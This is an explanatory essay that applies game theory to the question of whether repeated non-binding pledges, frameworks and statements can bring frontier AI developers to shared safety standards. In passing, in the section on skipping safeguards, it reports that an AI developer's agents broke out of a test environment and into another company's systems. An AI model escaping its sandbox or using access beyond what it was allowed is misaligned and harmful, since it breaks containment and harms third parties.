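# Can repeated non-binding signals bring AI developers to a shared safety standard?

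## What is being asked, and the four situations it could describe

Frontier developers, the companies that train some of the most capable AI models, tell the public and one another which safety rules they favour through published policies, surveys, open letters, pledges and statements by their chief executives. Nearly all of these are non-binding signals, meaning statements of preference or intention that the developers have no legal or contractual obligation to keep. Whether repeating them can bring rival developers to a shared standard for testing and safeguarding their strongest models depends on why they don't already have one, which could be for several quite different reasons.

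Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, for example, each test whether a new model would substantially help people who lack the training or resources to make a biological weapon, but they measure that help differently. Anthropic compares what people with basic scientific training could do with the model against what they could do with the online resources of 2023, assuming they have funding and up to a year. OpenAI compares against the tools available in 2021. Google DeepMind's threshold is a substantial increase in the ability of a "low-resourced actor" to cause a mass-casualty event, with no baseline year. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in 2023, compared these wordings as they stood in May 2025 in *Frontier AI Biosafety Thresholds* (2025). OpenAI kept the 2021 baseline in a later document, its *Frontier Governance Framework*.

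All three companies would gain from a common test because they could split the cost of building it and compare their results. A result from one laboratory now means little in another, because every threshold depends on an undefined word such as "significant" or "meaningful". The Frontier Model Forum concedes that this may get in the way of comparable benchmarks. But each company would presumably prefer its own test to become the common one, since it already has the staff, the software and the results from earlier models. The companies also have reason to disagree about strictness. A model looks more dangerous when compared with the tools of 2021 than with the online resources of 2023, so a threshold based on the 2021 baseline should, other things equal, be crossed sooner. A developer that crosses a threshold must add safeguards and perhaps accept a delay, and the company whose models are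 closest to the threshold would face these requirements first.

### What a shared standard would contain

A shared safety standard would be one set of rules covering five matters. Capability thresholds set the point at which a model needs extra protection. Evaluation methods specify how a developer tests whether a model has reached that point, including how hard testers must try to draw out its capabilities. Safeguards are the protections then required, such as filters on dangerous requests and security against theft of the model. Disclosure rules specify who is told the results, and outside audit means that someone other than the developer checks them.

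Developers' policies already address most of this to some extent. METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) is a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that tests frontier models, mostly in partnership with the companies that make them. Its *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) found nine recurring elements across twelve companies' policies, though only six of the twelve had all nine. Disclosure is difficult because the details of a biological evaluation could help an attacker. The Frontier Model Forum's *Preliminary Reporting Tiers for AI-Bio Safety Evaluations* therefore sorts information into what the public should see, what only trusted experts should see and what the developer should keep to itself.

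It is still undecided who would do the auditing. One candidate is the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the part of the Commerce Department that serves as the federal government's main point of contact with developers for voluntary model testing. Another is a standards body that does not exist yet. In September 2026 OpenAI said it was working with Anthropic and Google to create this body, which would be modeled on the US self-regulator for brokers and investment firms, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* cites people familiar with the plan as saying that the three companies meant to set it up without government oversight and hoped to launch it by early 2027.

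Two developers' written policies can become alike on all five matters (convergence on paper) without their actual testing, safeguards and release decisions becoming alike (convergence in conduct). Policies on biological risk have already converged to some extent. By May 2025 six companies had published slight variations on one core threshold, help for non-experts, and the Frontier Model Forum described this as an emerging consensus. Yet the Forum has also written that biological evaluations "can vary widely in both purpose and methodology". Business Standard's *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations* reported that in November 2026 most safety testing still took place inside the companies, each with its own framework. Two laboratories' policies could read the same even if one relied on a multiple-choice quiz and the other paid novices to attempt the bench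 work.

### How developers signal, and what it costs them

Game theorists use the term "cheap talk" for a message that requires no sacrifice from the sender, binds nobody and cannot be verified when it is sent. Some signals from developers fit this definition much more closely than others.

Answering an anonymous survey takes a few minutes, and the respondent risks nothing if the company later does the opposite of what they said.

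Executives make public statements under their own names, so they can at least be embarrassed by them. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told reporters that pacing AI development was in everyone's interest. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued for slowing down in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). Journalists and each man's own employees can later hold these statements against him, but how much that matters depends on whether anyone keeps track of them.

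Open letters carry a different risk, because employees who sign one may get into trouble with their employer. More than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies signed "Pacing the Frontier", a petition urging Washington to back an international framework able to slow AI development, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*. In this case, Altman said that OpenAI had helped shape the wording, which must have made signing safer there. Open letters also put pressure on the company through morale, since managers who ignore a position that their own researchers hold in public may lose some of them.

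Developers also make joint commitments. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies promised to publish safety policies, and METR counts four more that joined later. In November 2026, ten companies and six governments backed a "Paris call" that includes developing and adhering to common technical standards. Anthropic and OpenAI signed it, but Google and Meta did not. BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security* pointed out that it is unclear how anyone would enforce the call. So far, a signatory that breaks such a promise in front of its co-signatories risks only its reputation.

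A safety framework is a developer's policy on which capabilities call for which tests and safeguards. Frameworks are the most frequently repeated of these signals and the only ones with much legal exposure. METR's *Published company policies* lists nine versions of Anthropic's, from 1.0 in September 2023 to 3.4. California's Senate Bill 53 now requires large frontier developers to publish a framework and comply with it. Frameworks are binding to that extent, but each developer still chooses its own thresholds. OpenAI wrote its *Frontier Governance Framework* to meet the baseline requirements of the Californian law and the European Union's code of practice. It keeps a separate Preparedness Framework for its own approach, including practices that go beyond the law. The legal exposure therefore seems to attach mainly to the document closer to the legal minimum.

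Developers can also signal through acts, which can be stronger signals than words because they involve giving something up. On 30 November 2026 Amodei announced that Anthropic would delay the initial training of its next model by at least six weeks, which he called a significant concession. Anthropic's shares closed 15.9% higher that day, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. One day's share price has many causes, but the rise makes it hard to judge how much Anthropic sacrificed.

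### Four games

Suppose there are only two developers, A and B, and each must choose without knowing what the other will do. Each cell in the tables below gives A's payoff, then B's, and higher numbers are better. The numbers are invented, and for most purposes only their order matters. An outcome is stable (a Nash equilibrium) if neither developer could do better by changing its own choice alone.

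The format of an incident report is a pure coordination game: all parties gain by matching and none cares which option they match on.

| | B uses format 1 | B uses format 2 |
|---|---|---|
| A uses format 1 | 2, 2 | 0, 0 |
| A uses format 2 | 0, 0 | 2, 2 |

Both matching outcomes are stable and equally good, so the developers' only difficulty is knowing which one to expect. The Frontier Model Forum's draft scale for rating jailbreaks (techniques for getting a model past its safeguards) is an attempt at a shared format of this kind, open for comment until 21 December 2026, as Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* reported. Developers face only this difficulty over a report's layout and category names, but their interests diverge quickly over which incidents a company must report at all.

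Choosing an evaluation suite looks more like a battle of the sexes game, in which all parties want to use the same suite but each prefers a different one.

| | B uses A's suite | B uses B's suite |
|---|---|---|
| A uses A's suite | 3, 2 | 0, 0 |
| A uses B's suite | 0, 0 | 2, 3 |

Both developers do better if they choose the same suite, even the one that gives way. But if neither knows who will give way, in the balanced solution each picks its own suite three times in five. They then match only 48% of the time, and each can expect a payoff of 1.2, less than the 2 it would get by conceding.

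A dispute of this kind may be starting over how to measure capability in general. In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed industry-wide limits on AI development with perplexity as the shared metric, as Stanciuc reported in *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models* (2026). Perplexity measures how well a model predicts the continuation of a text. Pachocki acknowledged that the values are hard to compare between laboratories and miss the gains that models make by reasoning step by step. OpenAI's published values also come from internal code, so outsiders cannot check them, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026). A rival could strongly want a shared metric and still prefer one that did not originate in OpenAI's codebase.

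Suppose developers are choosing whether to hold back a release for further testing, and the delay helps only if they all delay. This is a stag hunt, in which every developer does best if all of them hold back, but a developer that holds back alone does worse than if it had not.

| | B delays | B releases |
|---|---|---|
| A delays | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
| A releases | 3, 0 | 2, 2 |

Joint delay and joint release are both stable. A would like to delay but isn't confident that B will. With these numbers, A should delay only if it thinks B is more than two-thirds likely to do the same. This threshold is much harder to meet with more rivals. If one release spoils the delay for everyone, and each of four rivals is independently 90% likely to hold back, the chance that all four do is only about 66%, just short of the two-thirds A needs.

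The remaining choice is whether to skip a costly safeguard. This can be a prisoner's dilemma, in which each developer gains by skipping the safeguard whatever the others do, but all are worse off if all skip it than if all had kept it.

| | B keeps the safeguard | B skips it |
|---|---|---|
| A keeps the safeguard | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| A skips it | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

If B keeps the safeguard, A gets 4 by skipping it and 3 by keeping it. If B skips it, A gets 1 by skipping it and 0 by keeping it. A therefore skips it in either case. B does the same for the same reason, so both get 1 when they could have had 3 by keeping it. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI's new monitoring takes about 20% in computing overhead. A competitor without such monitoring could use that capacity for customers or training. OpenAI still adopted it without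 waiting for anyone, after its agents broke out of a test environment and into another company's systems. There is no dilemma when the protection a safeguard gives its owner outweighs the burden of running it.

### Why it matters which game is being played

What a non-binding signal can achieve depends on which of the four situations developers are in. If they only need to know which format to expect, an announcement may be enough. If they are choosing a suite, a signal can help them settle on one, but each has a motive to announce its own favourite and wait. For a joint delay, the signal has to be believed, and a later section covers the conditions for that. If a developer does better by skipping the safeguard whatever its rival does, a promise to keep it doesn't change the payoffs. Changing them takes a penalty, a law, or a future in which the rival can retaliate.

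A stag hunt and a prisoner's dilemma are easy to confuse from outside. If the reward for releasing while the other developer waits rises from 3 to 5 in the table on delay, and nothing else changes, joint delay is no longer stable. Axios calls the slowdown problem a classic prisoner's dilemma because everyone may be safer if all slow down, but any laboratory that slows alone risks defeat. That description fits a stag hunt equally well. Telling them apart requires knowing whether a company would still go ahead if it were sure that all the others were holding back, which depends on the size of the commercial reward.

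The companies' own accounts give some support to both a stag hunt and a prisoner's dilemma. According to InfoCom, OpenAI calls for shared standards in *People must remain in control of the future* and cites its pause in training as a decision it had to make without knowing whether other laboratories were doing anything comparable. A company in a stag hunt would make that complaint. According to Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Delays New AI Model Training To Boost Safety and Security*, Amodei holds that voluntary action by individual companies will not be enough and that safety requirements must become mandatory, which is closer to what one would expect from someone who sees a prisoner's dilemma. I put limited weight on either account, if only because a company that meant to race regardless would also have good reason to say it would stop if the others did.

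A single standard can contain all four games. In the biological case, choosing a layout for the three companies' results is pure coordination, and choosing between the 2021 and 2023 baselines is a battle of the sexes. Holding a model back until every company has finished testing is a stag hunt, at least if a company would gain only modestly by releasing early. Paying for the safeguards once a model crosses the threshold may be a prisoner's dilemma. These parts also affect one another, because a developer that expects heavy costs after the threshold is crossed will argue for a laxer test, and it can present its case as a point about measurement without mentioning the costs. Companies should therefore agree soonest on formats and definitions, where conceding matters least to them, and they could agree on many such items without settling the expensive ones.

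## What theory says a costless message can do

Two developers that don't care which incident-report format they use can still fail to choose the same one, because each has to guess what the other will choose. *The Strategy of Conflict* (Schelling, 1980; first published in 1960) explains how people often solve this kind of problem without talking. Later economists asked how much talking adds when messages are costless and non-binding.

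### Focal points

Schelling gave people problems in which they won a prize only by making the same choice as a partner they couldn't talk to. They did much better than chance. He argued that most situations contain some clue that both parties can notice and expect each other to notice. The option that stands out in this way is a focal point. I choose it because I expect you to, and I expect that because you have the same reason to expect it of me.

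How much an option stands out (its salience) depends on who is looking. People lost on a circular plain might all walk to the centre, but only people who know some mathematics would try to meet at the centre of gravity of an irregularly shaped plain. An option also stands out more when it is unique. When Schelling showed people a map with many houses and one crossroads, they chose to meet at the crossroads, and when the map had many crossroads and one house, most chose the house.

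Focal points can work even when the parties' interests conflict. In one of Schelling's problems, two players won money only if both picked heads or both picked tails. Heads paid player A $3 and player B $2, and tails paid the reverse. Of 22 people in B's position, 15 still chose heads because they expected A to do the same. The result favors A, but B would probably have won nothing by choosing tails.

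Schelling thought much the same thing happens when people can talk. In most negotiations each side would rather concede a little more than lose the deal, and each knows this about the other, so almost no position looks final. A negotiator therefore needs a reason to stop at one point and not slightly beyond it. Someone who has demanded 60% can retreat to 50% and hold firm there, but if they retreat to 49%, the other side will expect them to keep sliding.

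This is why round numbers and precedents attract agreement. Within a few years of the Second World War, several Middle Eastern oil-royalty deals had converged on a 50–50 split. Governments funding UNRRA, the Allied relief agency, considered many formulas for their contributions and ended up with a flat 1% of gross national product, which was also the formula the United States preferred. Schelling's example suggests that a powerful party benefits when the option it favours is also the simple one.

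Schelling concluded that agreements reached without full communication need terms that differ from the alternatives in kind and not only in degree. In Europe, the armies of the Second World War refrained from using poison gas against one another, through what he considered a largely tacit agreement. Each side could expect the other to recognise a rule of "no gas", whereas "some gas" would have raised questions about how much, where and against whom. By this standard, "significant" and "meaningful" in developers' biological thresholds would make poor focal points. "No release until an outside laboratory has tested the model" would be a better one, though companies would still have to agree on what counts as a test.

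Much of the skill in bargaining lies in choosing how to describe the problem. Schelling asked two people with incomes of $100 and $150 to share a $25 tax without talking, and most chose to pay $10 and $15, in proportion to income. When he added details about family size and spending habits, most people chose an equal split instead. A party that dislikes the emerging focal point can therefore add definitions and data until nothing stands out. The first proposal also has an advantage, because there is not yet a rival proposal for people to expect. OpenAI may benefit from having proposed perplexity as the industry's shared metric, whatever the metric's technical merits.

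*Focal points in experimental bargaining games* separates focal points that depend on payoffs, such as an equal division, from those that depend on labels, such as precedent or alphabetical order. The paper treats this distinction as crucial for testing the theory, since people may choose an equal division just because they like equality. Developers would have trouble using a payoff-based focal point because no company can see what a safeguard costs its rivals, but they can all see precedents and round numbers.

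Farrell and Rabin (1996), in *Cheap Talk*, were surprised that economists put so much emphasis on silent coordination, since small groups can usually talk and the option that already stands out is seldom the best one. In their example, two people would naturally look for each other at a mediocre diner at the railway station, but one sentence would get them to a better restaurant. Frontier developers are few and can send one another messages, so the theory of what talk can do applies to them more directly than the theory of silent coordination.

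### Two tests for a promise

A costless message can affect what people earn if listeners respond to it. But there is always a stable outcome, which game theorists call babbling, in which nobody listens. The speaker has no reason to say anything meaningful to a listener who ignores everything, and the listener is right to ignore meaningless messages. Farrell and Rabin accept this logic but think the outcome is absurd among people who share a language. A real listener starts from the usual meaning of the words and then asks why the speaker would want people to believe them.

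They propose two tests for a message about what the speaker will do. The message is self-committing if the speaker has an incentive to follow through once the listener believes it. It is self-signalling if the speaker wants the listener to believe it only when it is true. The results of these tests differ across the four games.

| What the developer announces | Self-committing? | Self-signalling? |
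|---|---|---|
| "We will use format 1" (pure coordination) | Yes | Yes |
| "We will use our own evaluation suite" (battle of the sexes) | Yes | Yes, but the rival can announce the opposite |
| "We will delay" (stag hunt) | Yes | No |
| "We will keep the safeguard" (prisoner's dilemma) | No | No |

A developer announcing which report format it will use has no reason to lie, because a rival that believed the lie would choose a different one. One announcement is therefore enough for both companies to settle on the same format, unless they announce different formats at the same time.

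If each company prefers its own evaluation suite, both can make sincere announcements that leave them no closer to agreement. Farrell (1987), in *Cheap Talk, Coordination, and Entry*, analysed this problem for firms deciding whether to enter a market with room for only one of them, and noted that the analysis would apply equally to the choice of compatibility standards. Rasmusen (2001), in *Notes on Item 30*, explains that if one firm says "in" and the other says "out", they know which of them will enter, but if both say "in", they are in the same position as before the announcements.

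The same method works for the evaluation-suite game, in which the two companies match only 48% of the time without talk and each expects a payoff of 1.2. With talk, both announce a suite simultaneously. They follow the announcements if these agree, and otherwise choose as they would have without talking. In the balanced solution, each company names its own suite about 69% of the time. They then match about 70% of the time and each expects roughly 1.75. Each would still have done better by conceding at the start, which is worth 2. Farrell showed that talk can't produce complete coordination in such a game if the players' interests conflict even slightly. Farrell and Rabin add that a rigid convention may serve the players better than talk when nobody knows who should give way.

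In the prisoner's dilemma, a developer's promise to keep a safeguard isn't credible, because the developer wants its rival to keep the safeguard whatever it plans to do itself, and being believed gives it no reason to follow through. Farrell and Rabin point out that people playing for moderate stakes often behave as if they would rather cooperate when the other person does, which turns the dilemma into a coordination problem. It is doubtful how far this applies to companies deciding about a large share of their revenue.

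### Aumann's objection

Theorists disagree about the stag hunt. Joint delay is a stable outcome, so a promise to delay is self-committing. Robert Aumann nevertheless argued in *Nash Equilibria Are Not Self-Enforcing* (1990) that in some games of this kind the promise is worthless. The delay game in the previous section is one of them. A developer that intends to release wants its rival to delay (a payoff of 3 instead of 2), and so does one that intends to delay (4 instead of 0). A developer will therefore promise to delay whatever it intends, and its rival can't tell whether the promise is honest. Charness (2000), in *Self-Serving Cheap Talk*, quotes Aumann's conclusion that the agreement "conveys no information about what the players will do".

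An AI developer racing to release would presumably want its competitors to slow down, so a developer's public support for a joint pause doesn't show whether it intends to pause too.

One reply to Aumann's argument concerns timing. *When Are Nash Equilibria Self-Enforcing?* (Clark, Kay and Sefton, 1997) recounts that Farrell granted in 1988 that the argument was compelling if players decide what to do before they decide what to say, but thought matters much less clear if they speak first. A developer that hasn't yet decided may promise to delay, expect its rival to believe the promise, and then find that delaying is now its best choice. Zultan (2013) modeled this difference formally by treating the sender as two selves, one that signals and one that acts. The model was partly meant to explain an experiment by Charness in which messages helped people coordinate when they came before the action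 but not when they came after it. A chief executive who calls for a pause with the next training run already scheduled is closer to the case in which Farrell found Aumann's argument compelling.

Farrell and Rabin see the force of Aumann's argument, but their hunch is that talk would still do a good deal to help the two hunters cooperate. They also point to antitrust law, which discourages competitors from talking about prices. Suppose one of two competing firms says to the other, "You cut your output, and I'll cut mine." The firm would like its rival to accept whether or not it means to cut its own output, so the invitation fails the self-signalling test. Yet Farrell and Rabin think that experiments and common sense generally support the law on this, and if such talk never worked, there would be little reason to forbid it. I find this fairly persuasive, although firms that collude on prices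 usually deal with each other for years, so the argument is weaker for a single promise about a single model.

The objection also depends on the payoffs. In one of the games that Clark and colleagues studied, the cautious choice pays 800 points whatever the other player does. A player who means to be cautious gains nothing by misleading the other, so Aumann's argument doesn't apply. In their second game, the cautious choice pays 700 if the other player is also cautious and 900 if the other takes the risk, so such a player can gain by lying. The two games are otherwise almost identical. Clark and colleagues designed an experiment around this difference, and a later section gives the results.

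### How confident a developer must be

Suppose each of n developers must pay c to adopt a standard and gains b only if all of them adopt it. A developer that doesn't adopt pays nothing and gains nothing. If a developer thinks that each of the others will adopt with independent probability q, it thinks all n − 1 of them will adopt with probability q^(n−1). Its expected gain from adopting is b × q^(n−1) − c, so it should adopt if

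q^(n−1) > c/b.

If the cost is 4 and the benefit is 10, c/b is 0.4, and each of two developers needs to be only 40% confident in the other. With three developers, each must be more than 63% confident in each of the others, because 0.63 squared is about 0.4. With six, the threshold is 83%. The standard is equally valuable in each case, and the required confidence rises only because more companies could spoil it.

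Suppose there are six developers and each thinks any other is 75% likely to adopt. The chance that all five others adopt is about 24%, so adopting has an expected value of −1.6 and nobody adopts. Messages that raised each company's estimate to 90% would raise the joint chance to 59% and the expected value of adopting to +1.9. The messages matter here only because each company was holding back out of doubt about the others; they don't change anyone's payoffs.

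A few messages may be enough if listeners fully believe them. If one of the six makes a pledge that everyone is certain it will keep, each of the other five still has four rivals that might not adopt, and the chance that all four do is 32%. After a second such pledge, each undecided company has only three such rivals, and the chance that they all adopt is 42%, just above the 40% it needs. The four undecided companies should then adopt, so two credible pledges can bring in everyone. But the two that pledged need to foresee this. If they still think each of the other four is only 75% likely to adopt, they would do better to break their pledges.

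A new entrant can undo an agreement even if nobody's opinion of the existing members changes. Suppose six developers are each 85% confident that any other one will adopt the standard. Each sees a 0.85^5, or 44%, chance that all the others will adopt, which is above the 40% needed to make adopting worthwhile. If a seventh developer appears and they trust it equally, the chance falls to 0.85^6, or 38%, and none of them should adopt. The effect is larger if they trust the entrant less. Even six developers that were completely certain of one another should drop the standard if they thought the seventh was less than 40% likely to join.

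Two assumptions may make the example harsher than reality. The first is that the standard is worthless unless everyone adopts it. This might be roughly true of a pause meant to prevent anyone from building a certain kind of system, but a safeguard against theft protects its owner's model whatever rivals do. The second is that developers decide independently. They read the same news and watch one another, so their decisions are probably correlated, which raises the chance that all adopt for any given q. In the extreme case where the others all adopt or all refuse, a developer needs to be only 40% confident that they will adopt, however many there are.

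The example also leaves out the motive behind Aumann's objection, because a company that refuses the standard gains nothing from its rivals' restraint. Suppose it gains g when all the others adopt, perhaps by taking their customers. The condition becomes q^(n−1) > c/(b − g). If g is 3, six developers need confidence of about 0.89 instead of 0.83. Promises also become less informative, because a company that plans to refuse now has a reason to urge the others to adopt. Once g exceeds 6, no degree of confidence is enough, and the game is a prisoner's dilemma.

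### Reporting how dangerous a model is

Developers also send messages about what they know. A company that has tested its own model knows more about the danger than a regulator or a rival does, and it may want them to respond less strongly than they would if they knew everything. Crawford and Sobel (1982), in *Strategic Information Transmission*, found that in a situation like this, the sender of a costless report in effect divides the range of possible facts into intervals and reports only which interval the truth falls in. Kono and Kandori (2021), in *Corrigendum to Crawford and Sobel (1982) "Strategic Information Transmission"*, found mistakes in the proof of this result and supplied a correct one.

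In the best-known version, the danger is a number t, equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. The listener wants the strength of its response to equal t, and the developer wants it to equal t − d, where d is the developer's bias. Both sides know d. Each side's loss is the square of the distance between the actual response and the one it wanted.

Exact reports don't work here. If the listener believed them, the developer would understate the danger by d. The listener would then add d back, the developer would understate by 2d, and so on. With coarse categories, a developer may have no milder category worth lying for, because the next one down would produce a response much too weak even for its own taste. The largest number of distinguishable messages, N, is the largest whole number for which

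2N(N − 1)d < 1.

With a bias of 1/20, the developer can convey up to three levels of danger, because three messages give 2 × 3 × 2 × 1/20 = 0.6, which is below 1, while four give 1.2. With a bias of 1/4 or more, even two messages give at least 1, so the listener learns nothing.

The three levels differ in width. With a bias of 1/20, "low" covers danger from 0 to 0.53, "medium" from 0.53 to 0.87, and "high" everything above that. The listener responds to each report with the midpoint of its interval, which is 0.27 for "low" and 0.70 for "medium". If a developer's model has a danger of 0.55, the developer would like a response of 0.50. Truthfully reporting "medium" gets a response that is 0.20 too high, but reporting "low" would get one that is 0.23 too low, so the developer tells the truth.

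A report of "low" danger is therefore vague, because it covers more than half the range, while a report of high danger is quite precise. A form with five severity grades would not help, because at this bias the developer could credibly use only three of them. If a company wanted to exaggerate the danger, perhaps to make its AI look powerful or to get stricter rules imposed on its rivals, the pattern would reverse and its alarming reports would be the vague ones. The model assumes that listeners know which motive is at work, but listeners to AI developers often can't be sure, so the model may well overstate what reports of danger can convey.

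A developer can also say nothing. Farrell and Rabin describe a job applicant who prefers to keep information to herself whatever it is, so the employer learns nothing from her silence. Silence about evaluation results would be just as uninformative if every company preferred to withhold them, good or bad. An outside audit avoids this problem because a listener who can check a report doesn't have to ask why the company made it.

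### Why it matters who else heard

Suppose six developers tell one another in private calls that they support a standard. Each may end up fairly confident in the others without knowing how confident the others are in one another, and that uncertainty affects whether each developer will act. A fact is common knowledge if everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on without end. Ariel Rubinstein's 1989 electronic mail game shows how much can depend on the later steps of this chain.

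In a version with two developers, A sometimes finds a danger that calls for a joint delay, but usually it finds none and both should release. If there is a danger, delaying together is worth 2 to each, delaying alone is worth −3, and releasing is worth 0. When A finds a danger, its computer emails B. B's computer automatically confirms receipt, A's computer confirms the confirmation, and this continues until a message goes missing. Each message has a 1% chance of getting lost.

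If B receives nothing, it concludes that there is probably no danger, and it releases. If A has sent the first email and received no confirmation, either the email got lost (a 1% chance) or it arrived and the confirmation got lost (0.99 × 1%, or 0.99%). The chance that B never received the email is therefore 50.25%. Even if B would delay after receiving it, A's expected value from delaying is about −0.5, so A releases. Similarly, if B has received one email and no further reply, its own confirmation has probably gone missing, in which case A will release, so B should release too. The same reasoning applies however many messages get through, so both developers can know about the danger, and know that the other knows, and still release.

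The result seems wrong to most people, and it does require both parties to follow the reasoning through any number of steps. The practical lesson is less extreme. In the earlier example, two credible pledges were enough to bring in all six developers, but only if the two companies that pledged could foresee how the other four would respond. If they pledged in separate calls, they wouldn't know who had heard what and might reasonably back out. A statement that all six companies heard together would remove that doubt.

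In *Rational Ritual* (2001), the political scientist Michael Chwe argued that public ceremonies and advertisements during very popular broadcasts help people coordinate because everyone in the audience knows that the others are watching too. Schelling had similarly observed that when a government can easily remove the leaders of a revolt, people need a signal so clear that each can be sure everyone else reads it the same way, because they are safe only if they act together.

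A public message can establish that everyone heard a promise, but not that the speaker meant it, so Aumann's objection applies to a press conference as much as to a telephone call. Regulators, investors and customers also hear the message, which gives the speaker further reasons to slant it. But Schelling thought an outsider could send the signal instead of a competitor, even an outsider whose only claim to leadership was the ability to reach everyone at once.

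## What theory says repetition adds

Developers can signal repeatedly before making one decision, or they can alternate signals with actions. In the first case, they might answer the same survey three times, or exchange drafts for months, before deciding on a standard. This repetition can change what companies expect of each other and how hard they bargain. In the second case, a developer might publish a safety framework, release a model under it, then publish a new version and release another model, while its rivals watch what it does. A company can then also build or lose a reputation, and its rivals can retaliate.

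### Several rounds of talk before one decision

In the evaluation-suite game, one round of simultaneous announcements made a match more likely but far from certain. Farrell's method extends to more rounds, in which the developers announce again if their previous announcements clashed.

| Rounds available | Chance that a developer names its own suite in the first round | Chance of a match in the end | Expected payoff to each |
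|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 48% | 1.20 |
| One | 69% | 70% | 1.75 |
| Two | 84% | 78% | 1.96 |
| Three | 96% | 79.9% | 1.998 |

However many rounds the developers have, the chance of a match stays below 80% and each developer's payoff stays below 2, the amount it could have had by conceding at the start. A developer that will have another chance to agree has less reason to give way now. With three rounds ahead, it nearly always starts by naming its own suite, so its rival learns almost nothing from the first announcement. A standards body that polled companies several times before a final vote might likewise learn little from the early polls.

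Repeating a promise to delay a release doesn't help if the promise was uninformative the first time. Suppose an honest developer would promise a delay 90% of the time, and one that plans to release anyway would promise one 60% of the time. One promise then multiplies the odds that the developer is honest by 1.5, and five independent promises would multiply them by about 7.6. But a developer that had a reason to mislead its rivals in March probably still has it in June, so the later promises add much less. Further rounds are more useful if developers say something new. One might reveal that it would delay only if two named rivals did, and those two could answer in the next round.

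### When rivals can see what was done

A promise to keep a safeguard isn't credible in a single prisoner's dilemma. If developers face the same choice repeatedly, each has to consider how its rival will respond later.

Let T be the payoff from skipping the safeguard while the rival keeps it, R the payoff when both keep it, and P the payoff when both skip it. The discount factor, δ, is the value today of a payoff of 1 in the next period. Suppose both developers follow a rule called a grim trigger, under which each keeps the safeguard until either one skips it, and then skips it forever.

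A developer that keeps the safeguard gets R in every period, which is worth R/(1 − δ) in total. A developer that skips gets T once and P in every later period, worth T + δP/(1 − δ). Keeping the safeguard is at least as good if

R/(1 − δ) ≥ T + δP/(1 − δ),

which simplifies to

δ ≥ (T − R)/(T − P).

With T = 5, R = 3 and P = 1, δ must be at least 0.5. The developer gains 2 once by skipping and then loses 2 in every later period, so it must value the next period at least half as much as this one. (The earlier table on safeguards had a T of 4, which would lower the threshold to a third.)

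Repetition also changes the effect a message can have. If δ is 0.8 and a developer that keeps the safeguard alone gets 0, the totals over the whole future are as follows.

| | B follows the trigger rule | B always skips |
|---|---|---|
| A follows the trigger rule | 15, 15 | 4, 9 |
| A always skips | 9, 4 | 5, 5 |

This is a stag hunt. Following the rule is A's best choice if it thinks B is more than about 14% likely to follow it too. A non-binding signal can therefore be useful, since A can use it to tell B which rule A is following and what A would count as a breach. Aumann's objection still applies to the first promise, because a developer that plans to skip gets 9 instead of 5 if its rival believes it. But the rival sees the breach and won't believe that developer again.

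Conduct is also better evidence of reliability than talk. Suppose a reliable developer always keeps a burdensome safeguard and an unreliable one keeps it only half the time. Each period in which A keeps the safeguard then doubles B's odds that A is reliable, so three such periods raise even odds to 8 to 1. But a calculating developer could keep easy promises in order to break a difficult one later. A good record on report formats is therefore weak evidence of what a company will do when a safeguard threatens a major release.

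### Secrecy, weak tests and a short race

The threshold of 0.5 assumes that the rival notices a breach at once. If it takes k periods, the developer that skips gets T for k periods before the payoff falls to P, and the condition becomes

δ^k ≥ (T − R)/(T − P).

With the same payoffs, δ must be at least 0.84 if a breach takes four periods to show (k = 4), which is a year if each period is three months. The delay also raises the confidence that each developer needs in the other. When δ is 0.9 and breaches show immediately, a developer should follow the rule if it thinks its rival is at least about 6% likely to do so. When breaches take four periods to show, that threshold rises to about 36%. Secret training runs cause this kind of delay, because a rival may learn of a run only when the company releases the resulting model.

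If outsiders can't verify a developer's tests, a breach may never be discovered. When rivals have a one-in-four chance of catching a continuing breach in each period, δ must be at least 0.8. When the chance is one in ten, δ must be at least 0.91. False reports of a breach can also end the agreement. If evaluators make one in 5% of periods, a grim trigger ends the agreement after 20 periods on average, even if everyone complies.

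A belief that the race may soon end lowers δ, because δ includes the chance that there will be a next period. Suppose a developer's breaches take four periods to show, and it would value the next period at 95% of this one if the next were sure to come. It should keep the safeguard only if it thinks the race is less than about 11% likely to end in any given period. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) uses a race game that lasts at least five rounds and then has a 20% chance of ending after each one, which gives a δ of 0.8. In the safeguard example, that would be enough for restraint if breaches took three periods to show, but not if they took four. If everyone knows which round is the last, nobody has a reason to hold back in it, so nobody has a reason to hold back in the round before, and so on back to the first round.

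Retaliation can sustain cooperation when players are patient and don't know when their interaction will end. Late detection means they must be more patient, but it doesn't rule out restraint. *The Tragedy of Productivity* (Dasdan, 2025) is therefore too strict in requiring infinite repetition and perfectly observable actions as well as patience. It argues that AI development does not meet these conditions, and all three are indeed doubtful for frontier developers. A shortfall in one also makes the others harder to satisfy.

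Even when developers are patient and can see everything, repetition doesn't guarantee a good result. If each expects the other to skip the safeguard in every period, skipping it is the best response at any value of δ. Folk theorems in economics show that patient players can sustain many patterns of behavior, good and bad. Developers could use the same threat of retaliation to uphold a lax test, and an outsider who saw only that they all complied might mistake this arrangement for a safety agreement.

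### Models of the race itself

In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, every period is the same, but AI developers are building something that grows more capable and possibly more dangerous. Several models are meant to capture this change, but most include no messages.

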